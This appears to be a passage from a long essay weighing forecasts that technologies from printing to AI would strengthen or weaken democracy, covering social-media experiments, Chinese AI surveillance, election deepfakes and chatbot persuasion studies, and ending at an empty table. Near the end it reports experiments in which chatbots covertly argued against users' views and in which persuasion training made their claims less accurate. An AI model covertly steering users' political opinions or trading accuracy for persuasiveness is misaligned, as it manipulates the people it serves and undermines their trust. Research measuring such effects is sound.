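The prevailing view of social media had turned from hope to alarm long before Magyar won in Hungary, and most of that change took little more than a year. Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, the United States elected Donald Trump that November, and many commentators blamed false stories that had spread on Facebook. In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that accounts linked to Russia had bought about 3,000 ads. A few weeks later, Lever (2017) wrote in *Social media and democracy* that optimism was fading as fears grew about the same networks that had helped the Arab protesters.

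The claim that social media undermines democracy predicts that a technology will push politics in one direction, so it needs the same tests as the earlier claim that new technologies favor democracy. The usual argument is that platforms show people whatever keeps them reading, which is often angry or false, and that users then come to hate the other side, distrust elections, and vote for leaders who weaken the courts and the press. Researchers can measure the early steps fairly well, but the last is harder to attribute to social media because it also depends on parties, judges and the economy.

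### Who the old media kept out

In *From Liberation to Turmoil* (2017), Tucker, Theocharis and colleagues tried to explain how the same platforms could raise hopes in dictatorships and fears in democracies. They argued that social media gives a voice to people whom the mainstream media exclude. In an autocracy, those people include democrats. In a democracy, they include protest movements such as Occupy Wall Street, but also neo-Nazis and white nationalists. Social media helps all of them find sympathizers who live far away.

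They added that people can also use the platforms to silence others. Their Washington Post article *Is Social Media to Blame for Violence at the U.S. Capitol?* (2017, updated after the riot of January 2021) describes three methods: fear (threats and arrests), friction (making information harder to reach), and flooding, the tactic of China's government commenters. Extremists in democracies have since copied flooding, with the help of bots.

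Tucker and colleagues concluded that social media is "neither inherently democratic nor nondemocratic". This resembles the neutral-tool claim but leads to a more definite prediction, that the platforms' effects should differ between autocracies and democracies if they mainly help people whom the old media kept out.

### The Pew and Elon canvass

In July 2019 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology developers, academics, activists and others how the use of technology would affect "core aspects of democracy and democratic representation" by 2030. Of the 979 people who answered, 49 percent expected it mostly to weaken them, 33 percent expected it mostly to strengthen them, and 18 percent expected little change, according to *Many Tech Experts Say Digital Disruption Will Hurt Democracy*. The organizers invited more than 10,000 people and let them pass the link on, so the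 sample was not random. Three-quarters of those who gave their location lived in North America.

Elon University's release of the same title quotes some of their reasons. Jonathan Grudin, a researcher at Microsoft, thought digital media overwhelm people with the complexity of the world, so that many turn to simple solutions from would-be tyrants. Beth Noveck of New York University expected citizens to help draft policies and check whether governments carried them out. Mary Alice McCarthy, a policy analyst at New America, said the result depended on whether both American parties would support strong rules on misinformation. Many respondents also expected people to react to the damage. In Pew Research Center and Elon University's *Experts Predict More Digital Innovation by 2030 Aimed at Enhancing Democracy* (2020), 84 percent foresaw significant social and civic innovation within the decade.

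The question is more specific than Clinton's prediction because it includes a date and a direction, but it doesn't specify a place, measure or comparison. The yearly declines reported by Freedom House continued after the canvass, as the pessimists would expect. But those declines began in 2006, the year Facebook opened to the general public, so someone could have made the same forecast by extending the trend, without considering technology.

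To settle the matter, the organizers would have to choose a measure, such as V-Dem's index. The word "mostly" also requires them to decide how to weigh a gain in participation against a loss of trust. They would then need to compare countries with and without smartphones, but by 2030 every large country will have them. The best substitutes are studies of places that got the technology at different times and experiments that take it away from randomly chosen people.

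### Mobile internet and trust in government

Martin Gurri, a former CIA analyst, wrote in *The Revolt of the Public* that the more information reaches people through social media, "the more illegitimate any political status quo will appear", in dictatorships and democracies alike. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) quotes this passage and provides the best test of it.

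Guriev and colleagues studied 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for people to browse freely and watch video on a phone. They matched coverage maps with Gallup surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. Because regions of the same country got 3G at different times, the researchers could compare how opinion changed in regions that got it sooner and later. They confirmed the results using lightning as an instrumental variable, as Manacorda and Tesei had done for earlier phones in Africa.

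In an average region, 39 percent of people gained 3G coverage over the decade. This expansion lowered the share of residents who had confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. It raised the share who thought the government was corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77 percent. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change. The older 2G networks, which carried little more than calls and texts, did not lower approval of the government.

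These results show that Gurri's word "any" was too broad. Where the government censored the internet, 3G did not reduce confidence in government, although more people went online. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised confidence. Guriev and colleagues explain this by what people already believed. If voters in two countries both think that three ministers in ten take bribes, then learn online that the true number is six in the first country and one in the second, confidence will fall in the first and rise in the second.

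Some of the lost trust in government was deserved. After the Panama Papers, a leak of files on offshore companies, people in regions with 3G became more likely than people elsewhere to think their government corrupt. 3G also reduced confidence in government more where the government controlled newspapers and television but not the internet. These findings support the earlier optimists, who expected uncensored information to hurt rulers with something to hide.

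The European results support the pessimists. Guriev and colleagues examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies between 2007 and 2018. In an average region, the spread of 3G cut the governing party's share of the vote by 4.7 percentage points and raised the share of right-wing populists by 4.6 points and of left-wing populists by 3.6. Other opposition parties, including the Greens, gained nothing. If voters had only learned that their government was performing badly, some would probably have chosen a moderate alternative. The researchers say that better information cannot fully explain the pattern, but they had no data to test whether false stories were responsible.

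### A review of 496 studies

Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022) collected 496 articles published before mid-September 2021 for *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* and classified each reported effect as good or bad for democracy. Digital media was mostly associated with more political participation and, less clearly, with more knowledge and a wider range of news. It was also associated with lower trust in institutions and more polarization, populism and hate.

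The good effects appeared mostly in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and the bad ones mostly in Europe and the United States, roughly as Tucker and colleagues' argument predicts. Part of the difference depends on interpretation. Falling trust in government is a danger sign in an established democracy but may be a first step towards freedom in a dictatorship, so Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues declined to label such effects in authoritarian countries as good or bad.

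The review counts results without measuring how large they were, so it is better evidence about the direction of effects than about their size. Only 24 of the articles could separate cause from correlation. None of those 24 examined political participation in the authoritarian regimes of Africa or the Middle East, although the Arab uprisings had inspired much of the original optimism. There are also signs that the reported benefits are exaggerated. For outcomes such as participation and knowledge, studies that did not share their data reported 103 beneficial effects and 33 harmful ones, while those that did reported 19 and 14.

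### The 2020 election experiments

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics run experiments on its platforms around the 2020 American election. The academics took no payment and had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether seeing mostly posts from their own side makes people extreme. The median American user got 50 percent of what they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups and 15 percent from the other side. Only about 7 percent of what users saw was about politics. For three months, the researchers reduced the like-minded share from 54 to 36 percent for a randomly chosen part of a sample of 23,377 users. This had no detectable effect on any of their eight main measures, which included hostility toward the other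 party and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

In a parallel experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but over three months their political attitudes did not change significantly.

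Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users for *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They paid about a quarter of them $150 to stay off their platform for the six weeks before election day, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week.

| Outcome | Effect of leaving Facebook, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
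|---|---|---|
| Political participation | −0.167 | Yes |
| Knowledge of recent news | −0.098 | Yes |
| Ability to tell true claims from false ones | +0.042 | No |
| Favoring one's own party over the other | −0.031 | No |
| Belief that the election was legitimate | Less than 0.04 either way | No |

For comparison, college graduates scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on news knowledge than other people. Participation fell mostly in online activities, such as posting about politics and signing petitions, and turnout did not change. People who left Facebook also reported casting slightly fewer net votes for Trump. The effect was equivalent to 1.3 percent of his voters switching to Joe Biden, but it just missed the preset threshold for statistical significance.

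### Objections about timing and length

Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm, many of them to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the comparison group in the feed experiments did not see the usual feed throughout. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent during this period. Guess and colleagues had reported 41 percent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the newest-first feed, and much of that gap may come from the emergency changes. Their experiment therefore can't show what the ordinary algorithm does. The changes matter less for the findings of Allcott and colleagues, because their participants could return to the platforms the day after the election.

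A more serious problem is that all three studies were short. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that hostility between American partisans has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. They estimate that five extra weeks off Facebook reduced it by 0.031 standard deviations. That effect is small and uncertain, but if the estimate is accurate, the break undid about a year and a half of growth, with a margin of error from zero to three years. An effect too small to detect in one autumn could matter if it built up over a decade, though it could also fade as soon as people returned.

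These experiments also removed or altered the platforms for individuals while everyone else kept using them as usual. People who left Facebook still talked to friends who used it and watched television programs that covered what happened on it. Guriev and colleagues compared whole regions over ten years, so their results include effects that spread from person to person. That may explain why they found political consequences where the American experiments found few, but the two kinds of study also measured different outcomes in different countries.

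### Newer experiments on X

Nyhan and colleagues changed whose posts people saw, which reduced uncivil content only from 3.2 to 2.8 percent of views. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment that changed the amount of hostility directly. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, the researchers' software reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, without needing the company's cooperation. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hatred or antidemocratic attitudes, and the software moved them up or down. This shifted people's feelings toward the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers compared to three years of change in the United States. The study does not show how long the shift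 lasted.

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya suggest another reason why the Meta experiments found so little. In 2023 they assigned American users of X to either the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm moved toward conservative positions on several issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. An experiment that turns an algorithm off may therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had. Neither change had a significant effect on hostility between the parties.

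The evidence that social media makes people believe falsehoods is weaker. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) tracked the devices of 624 Americans during the 2020 election and 1,010 during the COVID-19 pandemic, and repeatedly asked them to judge recent claims as true or false. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people averaged about 0.75. Those who spent more time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram did no worse. Time spent is a crude measure that counts an hour of cooking videos the same as an hour of conspiracy theories. The data were also collected before Twitter and Meta loosened their moderation.

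### How wider entry weakens good and bad governments

Before social media, a small number of people decided who could speak to a whole country. In Peru, Montesinos paid them to keep his crimes off television. In the United States, private station owners eventually stopped selling airtime to Father Coughlin. Social media lets newcomers get around both kinds of gatekeeper. Guriev and colleagues describe how a 2017 YouTube video exposed the corruption of Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's prime minister, and how false stories spread on WhatsApp during Jair Bolsonaro's successful 2018 campaign for president of Brazil.

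Social media can hurt a corrupt ruler by spreading true accusations that censorship had hidden, but it can also hurt an honest institution, because making an accusation takes less time than checking it. After the 2020 election, American courts rejected dozens of lawsuits that challenged the results, and recounts in the disputed states confirmed that Biden had won, but most Republicans still told pollsters that his victory was not legitimate. Facebook contributed only a little to this belief. People who had left Facebook were less likely to believe that millions of ballots were fraudulent, but no more likely to think that elections in general were free of fraud. Trump made the accusation himself, and television carried it to people who never used Facebook.

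Even true reports can disproportionately reduce trust in a sound institution. Guriev and colleagues found that 3G made people react more strongly to actual corruption cases in countries with less corruption, probably because each case there is bigger news. A court system that prosecutes its one crooked judge may therefore lose more trust than one where bribery is routine.

In Europe, 3G reduced the vote for governing parties even when they were populist. A leader who wants to dismantle courts and elections usually needs several terms to do it, and the technology that helps such a leader win office also makes it harder to stay there. This protection depends on a free internet, because Guriev and colleagues found no loss of confidence in government where the government censored the internet.

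## AI surveillance and persuasion, predicted and measured

While researchers were still studying how mobile internet affected trust in governments, some writers began predicting that artificial intelligence (AI) would favor the governments that controlled information most tightly.

### Harari and the reply to him

The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, described democracy and dictatorship as rival systems for processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship gathers them in one place. Harari argued that nobody in the twentieth century could process that much information centrally, which was one reason the Soviet economy lagged behind the American one. AI can process it, and machine learning works better with more data. A government that ignores privacy and pools the records of a billion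 people should therefore get better algorithms than one with partial records on a million. (He also expected automation to cost ordinary workers their political power, which is a separate argument.)

Harari wrote "may" and "might" throughout and gave no date beyond "soon", so his forecast is hard to score. His claim that concentrated data produces better AI is fairly definite, though. Eight years later, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that American companies often provide the most capable systems, while firms in authoritarian countries develop many of the widely available open ones. Developers trained these systems largely on public text, so a dictator's private files were less of an advantage than Harari supposed. Those files could still matter in policing, where the state holds records that nobody else has.

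The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, thought Harari had overlooked how hard it is for a dictatorship to learn whether its policies worked. In a democracy, voters, journalists and opposition parties report bad news, but in a dictatorship people have good reasons to hide it. China had an online system for reporting new diseases when the coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, but local officials did not enter the data, so a faster computer in Beijing would not have helped. The officials also punished the doctor who first reported the illness and kept announcing that there were no new cases.

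Farrell and colleagues argued that machine learning can make this worse. If police train a model on arrest records to find likely dissidents, it will flag the groups they already arrest. The police will then arrest more people from those groups, and the new records will seem to confirm the model. People affected in a democracy can protest or sue with some chance of success, but in a dictatorship the officials share the model's biases and criticizing it is dangerous. Farrell and colleagues expected bad policy and eventually unrest, but they gave no date either.

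I think both arguments can be right, because a ruler needs more than one kind of information. Cameras and phone records can help him see who is meeting whom, but they do little to show him that a farm policy is failing. The measured effects of surveillance in China mostly involve finding and deterring people, and Harari's case is stronger there.

### Facial recognition and protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it works. The researchers collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 and matched them with government purchasing records, which included 28,023 public security contracts with AI firms. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

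Unrest led police to buy more facial recognition. When a prefecture (an area between a province and a county) had one standard deviation more unrest in one quarter, its police bought about 0.20 standard deviations more of it in the next. The estimate was higher, between 0.35 and 0.38, when Beraja and colleagues used only the unrest they could predict from the weather. Police also bought more surveillance cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers and putting a larger share of the new ones in desk jobs.

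Measuring whether the technology worked was harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might suggest that facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues looked instead at how prefectures responded to weather that made unrest more likely. One standard deviation more police AI cut the extra unrest from such weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought cameras, the cut was about half, although cameras without AI made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, so the result probably does not just reflect modern, well-run local governments.

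This is the best evidence that AI suppresses protest, but not very strong evidence. The main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, though two of the four versions meet the usual 5 percent level. The police also chose when to buy AI, so they may have changed their methods in other ways at the same time. Beraja and colleagues checked two such possibilities, police hiring and the career ambitions of local leaders, and neither explained the result. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

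They also found that firms that won a police contract after a period of unrest released about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 percent. Some of these products were for commercial customers. The firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry, repression helped to finance new technology, contrary to Shultz's argument in the 1980s that a government could not both control its people tightly and keep up with advanced technology.

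### Surveillance and arrests

Identifying opponents more accurately may also change how a dictator treats everyone else. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) models a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied people. The ruler therefore has to keep the whole population fairly content with welfare and public services, so that the mildly dissatisfied do not join the committed opponents. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on the rest of the population.

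Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, which linked population databases to monitoring of the internet, hotels and transport. If a petitioner on the police blacklist booked a train ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerted the local police, who went to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures finished the first phase by 2005. County governments in those prefectures then spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on public security than county governments elsewhere, depending on the statistical method. They also spent less on welfare and agriculture.

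In the second phase, 660 counties piloted networks of street cameras. Each detained about 0.1 more political activists a year than other counties did, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. That comes to only about 66 extra detentions a year in total. But the figures come from human rights groups' lists, which must miss many cases, and arresting one organizer can prevent a protest by hundreds of people.

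Prefectures that finished early may have had more ambitious police forces, though before they finished, their security spending had followed a path similar to that of other prefectures. A bigger limitation is that most of this surveillance did not use AI. The first phase consisted of databases and keyword searches, and facial recognition came later. Xu's results are good evidence that digital surveillance helps a dictatorship repress selectively, and AI probably does the same more cheaply.

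Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that surveillance in China makes ordinary people more careful to follow everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being watched and revise their estimate of the risk of punishment. Studies of the first few years after the police install a system could therefore overstate its long-term effect.

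### Digital repression in 2021 and 2025

The broadest figures for other countries are the digital repression scores that Feldstein and Joshi reported. The average score rose between 2021 and 2025, and the number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91. Feldstein and Joshi call AI a big factor in the increase, because it lets security forces sift messages, bank records and location data much faster than people can, and because it has become cheap enough for poorer governments to buy.

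This is plausible, but the scores do not show it. Some of the repression they cover needs no AI, such as internet shutdowns. Several governments also had new reasons to repress in those years. Myanmar's army faced widespread resistance to its coup of February 2021, Russia blocked Facebook after invading Ukraine in 2022, and Iran faced mass protests later that year. Beraja and colleagues found that unrest also leads police to buy AI, so repression and AI use could rise together even if AI caused none of the repression. According to Freedom House, internet freedom had already been falling for a decade by 2021.

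The number of countries above the average is even less informative, because the average changed. If every country's score had doubled, the same countries would still have been above average. A proper test would use only the surveillance part of the index and compare countries that bought AI systems at different times.

Feldstein and Joshi also report increases in countries that used to score low, including the United States, Italy and Argentina. If AI favors autocracy, it might do so by weakening democracies as well as by strengthening dictators. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, including American license plate readers, British facial recognition vans and the policing platform that China uses in Xinjiang. They found the same features enabling abuse in both democracies and autocracies, such as pooled government records, gaps in regulation,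 and staff who skipped required human checks. They had expected these features to differ greatly between regimes. They chose the six systems partly because public documents described them, so the comparison cannot show how common these problems are.

### The calibration dilemma

Any system that scores people by how dangerous they seem needs a cutoff. If the police set it low, they will harass many innocent people, and if they set it high, they will miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that it is especially severe because serious opponents are rare.

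Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million would organize a protest, and the police have a model that flags 99 percent of organizers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The model would flag 990 organizers and 99,990 other people. About 99 percent of the people it flags would therefore not be organizers, even though it classifies 99 percent of the population correctly.

Harari's article reports a false alarm from October 2017. A Palestinian laborer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!", which Facebook's software mistranslated as "Hurt them". Israeli forces arrested him, then released him when they discovered the mistake.

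The table compares the model above with a stricter cutoff and with a much better model. The error rates are invented for illustration.

| | Organizers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are organizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (99% detection, 1% false alarms) | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Same model, stricter cutoff (80%, 0.1%) | 800 | 9,999 | 7% |
| Better model (99%, 0.01%) | 990 | About 1,000 | 50% |

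The stricter cutoff flags about 90,000 fewer innocent people but misses 190 more organizers. The better model avoids most of this tradeoff because it catches as many organizers as the original while flagging a hundredth as many innocent people. When threats are rare, a model needs an extremely low false alarm rate to be useful, but better models can have lower rates. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events.

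The police can also run a second check on the people they have flagged. If it keeps 90 percent of the organizers and 5 percent of the innocent, 891 organizers and about 5,000 innocent people remain. Officers used to do this work by hand. Language models that can read messages and bank records make it much cheaper, so AI progress may ease the dilemma even if the first screening never improves. The gain is smaller if both checks rely on the same evidence and make the same mistakes.

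Anastasopoulos and Lian give two other reasons to doubt that better models will solve the problem, and I find these more convincing. People adapt by leaving their phones at home, wearing masks or using code words. Local officials also distort the data, hiding incidents when their superiors want calm and exaggerating threats when they want vigilance. In addition, the police can't measure their false alarm rate, because nobody knows who would have organized a protest if the police had left them alone. If they use past arrests as a substitute for that knowledge, they recreate the loop that Farrell and colleagues described.

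These problems are much smaller when the police are looking for a specific person, and Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for this. Moscow's metro cameras helped the police find Nikolay Glukhin, who had demonstrated alone in 2019. He later won his case at the European Court of Human Rights.

### Whether a regime minds false alarms

How much a false alarm hurts the regime depends on what the police do next. If they only watch the people they flag, or stop them from buying train tickets, 100,000 mistakes may do the regime very little harm.

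Some governments tolerate mistakes even in deciding whom to detain. According to Chinese documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the Xinjiang platform listed 24,412 people as suspicious in a single week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps and placed 706 under criminal detention. The government was detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale, so it had little reason to worry about which of them were harmless.

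The deterrent also survives a high number of false alarms. In the worked example, most of the people the police bring in are innocent, but an organizer is 99 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else, so someone thinking of organizing a protest still has a strong reason not to. The deterrent would fail only if the police picked people almost at random, because staying quiet would then offer no protection.

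Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that false alarms cause a backlash, and their main example is China's pandemic controls. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine someone to their home. In 2022 officials in Henan Province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest. In November, demonstrations against the controls broke out in several cities, and on December 7 the government abruptly lifted most restrictions.

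This shows that arbitrary control can do serious damage when it falls on the majority. But it is weak evidence about AI prediction, because lockdowns confined whole neighborhoods regardless of any model's predictions about the residents. It fits the argument of Farrell and colleagues, who had written a few months earlier that the policy was leaving people hungry and damaging the economy. However, the government changed course within weeks of the protests and stayed in power, so it could still learn from its mistakes, though only after they had done great harm.

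Iran's experience casts doubt on the idea that AI makes dictators safe. After protests began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to identify women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026 millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979. Security forces shot at the crowds, and Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras had not deterred the protesters, but the regime survived. AI's errors limit how easily and quietly a government can repress people, but a government willing to kill thousands can still use force.

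### Generated fakes in the 2024 elections

Another prediction was that AI would flood democratic elections with convincing lies. More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, and the Forum attributed part of the danger to AI. The same month, as many as 25,000 New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to "save" their vote for November instead of voting in the primary, which Biden won anyway.

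Fakes appeared in many countries, but they did not overwhelm the elections. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Meta had an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers can miss a good fake, but independent evidence supports the same conclusion. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections collected by the magazine *Wired* and found no deceptive intent in half. They judged that people could have produced most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

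Political lies were already plentiful, so making them easier to produce with AI changed little. The most serious case of online manipulation that year was in Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election. Intelligence agencies had described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, but it relied mainly on networks of accounts and paid influencers rather than AI. AI sometimes helped politicians whom the state had silenced. In Pakistan, the party of Imran Khan, a former prime minister, used an AI copy of his voice to give speeches while he was in prison. Candidates the party supported won more seats than any other group, though its rivals formed the government.

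The warning was fairly clear and included a date and a mechanism, but it was wrong about 2024. That failure is weaker evidence about later elections, because AI can now produce far better video and audio. The evidence that the fakes of 2024 mattered little is mostly that they were rare, since hardly any research has measured how many votes they changed.

### How far chatbots change minds

Harari worried more about manipulation than about fakes. He wrote that bots might learn to "press our emotional buttons" better than our mothers can, and that democratic politics would then become a puppet show. Farrell and colleagues thought this unlikely. They reasoned that algorithms are not very good at getting people to buy one of two nearly identical products, and are probably much worse at changing political beliefs.

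Experiments with chatbots have since shown that Farrell and colleagues were too skeptical. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* describes a study in *Nature* that randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale of preference. That was roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. In similar experiments during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they already knew so much about Trump. (A shift of 3.9 points in preference does not mean that 3.9 percent of voters changed sides.)

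For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This differs somewhat from the danger Harari described, in which AI persuades people by knowing their secret fears.

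*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports large experiments in which conversations with a chatbot had sizable effects on political behavior as well as opinions. Measuring behavior matters because people might agree with a chatbot in a survey and then do nothing about it.

In all these experiments, people had agreed to have a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary life. For eight weeks, participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the conversation allowed. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which would be one point on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation were 30 points. The shift was statistically significant, but only about a tenth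 of the effect that a single persuasive conversation had on people from the same sample.

The researchers chose basic income because attitudes to it should be easy to change, so the effect on attitudes to a familiar candidate would probably be even smaller. They point out that many people avoid politics when they can, just as the first American television viewers preferred entertainment to news. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to make its chatbot bring up politics more often or argue more forcefully. Outsiders could detect that by regularly sending the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political.

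The experiment tested a company that hides what it is doing from users who can easily look elsewhere. In China, the state openly regulates what chatbots may say. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe rules that require generative AI services to verify users' identities, follow the government's content policy and submit politically sensitive functions to human review. Nobody has yet measured what happens to people's political views after years of using a chatbot that leaves out what the government doesn't want them to know.

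## How the predictions failed and what they got right

Ten of the best-known predictions, made between 1641 and 2024, turned out as follows.

| Technology | Prediction | Proposed mechanism | Who came to control it | Outcome | Direction right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Plattes, 1641: people will no longer accept oppression | Common people learn their rights | Licensed printers in most countries, competing ones in a few | Dissent spread, but most parliaments met less often | Only in some countries |
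| Radio | Cantril and Allport, 1935: listeners will feel more equal | Everyone hears the same program | Private networks, a public corporation or the state | Helped the Weimar government, then Hitler | No single direction |
| Radio | Adorno and Horkheimer, 1944: the speaker's word becomes absolute | Listeners cannot reply | As above | Strengthened Hitler, but won American voters more relief | Under a dictator, yes |
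| Television | Sarnoff, 1941: a more united nation that judges candidates better | Voters see candidates close up | Private networks in the US, states in much of the world | American midterm turnout fell | Mostly no |
| Computers | Shultz, 1985: communist states must open up or fall behind | Growth needs machines that spread information | States, which rationed or supervised them | The Soviet Union fell, largely for other reasons; China grew and stayed closed | Not in China |
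| Internet | Clinton, 2000: liberty will spread in China | Private business and free information weaken the party | State carriers and licensed companies | Over 1.1 billion users and more repression | No |
| Social media | Ghonim, 2011: internet access liberates a people | People see that others will protest | Private platforms, which governments can block or take over | More protests, few new democracies | On protest, yes; on regimes, mostly no |
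| Digital media | Half of Pew and Elon's experts, 2019: democracy weaker by 2030 | Falsehood and anger spread easily | A few large companies | European governing parties lost votes; American experiments found small effects | Undecided |
| AI surveillance | Harari, 2018: AI may favor tyranny | One center can process everyone's data | Police forces and their suppliers | Less unrest where Chinese police bought more AI | For policing, partly |
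| AI fakes | World Economic Forum survey, 2024: a leading short-term risk | Convincing lies become cheap | Anyone with a computer | Few fakes, with little sign that they changed results | Not in 2024 |

None of the ten predictions came true without qualification, but few were flatly wrong. In most cases the forecaster described a real mechanism but misjudged where it would work or how far its effects would reach.

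### Recurring errors

Forecasters often judged a technology by its first users, but the way people use a new medium politically in its early years is a poor guide to how they will use it once it is widespread. Wireless amateurs were talking to each other years before most families bought radios that could only receive, and the Egyptians who organized on Facebook in 2011 were far more political than those who joined later. People shut out of the established media have the most reason to try a new medium, and the police have little reason to watch it while few people use it.

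Many forecasters also assumed that rulers would not adapt. Condorcet thought a censor would have to catch every dangerous book, and Clinton thought China would have to catch every message. Governments found it easier to threaten the printers and companies that passed on the books and messages. Some forecasters who predict that AI will make dictators secure similarly assume that citizens will not adapt, but citizens have already responded to cameras with masks and code words.

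Ownership can change faster than technology, but most forecasts ignored it, in effect assuming that the owners would stay the same. German radio began to help the Nazis within weeks of Hitler becoming chancellor, and a state-controlled company took over the Russian channel NTV sixteen months after the channel had reduced the vote for the government's party.

Another mistake was to treat an effect on protests or votes as an effect on the regime. NTV did not keep Putin out of the presidency, and the crowds in Tahrir Square removed a president without making Egypt a lasting democracy. For a new medium to turn a dictatorship into a democracy, people must use it for politics, enough of them must act on what they learn, the ruler must fall, and the successors must accept that they can lose office. If each step had a 70 percent chance once the one before it had happened, the chance of all four would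 be about 24 percent, so democracy would be unlikely even though each step was likely.

Forecasters also credited technology with changes that had other causes. Some credited the internet with the fall of the Berlin Wall, and others blame smartphones for a democratic slowdown that began long before people had them.

These errors were hard to notice because few predictions gave a date or a measure. Plattes gave neither, and Harari wrote only that the change might come soon.

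Opinion tended to reverse with the latest dramatic event. Commentators praised social media after the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt were ousted in 2011, and many feared it after the Brexit referendum and Trump's election in 2016. Facebook had changed in those years, but much less than people's opinion of it. Reagan's prediction that the microchip would bring down totalitarianism seemed far more plausible in 1990 than in the weeks after the Tiananmen killings of June 1989, though computers had hardly changed.

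Some of these mistakes were avoidable at the time. In 2000, Drake, Kalathil and Boas examined what Chinese officials and internet companies were already doing and found that the companies were policing their own users.

### Mechanisms that were real but conditional

Researchers have measured several of the mechanisms that forecasters proposed and found that these worked in some places but not in others, in a fairly consistent pattern.

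| Effect | Where it appeared | Where it was weak, absent or reversed |
|---|---|---|
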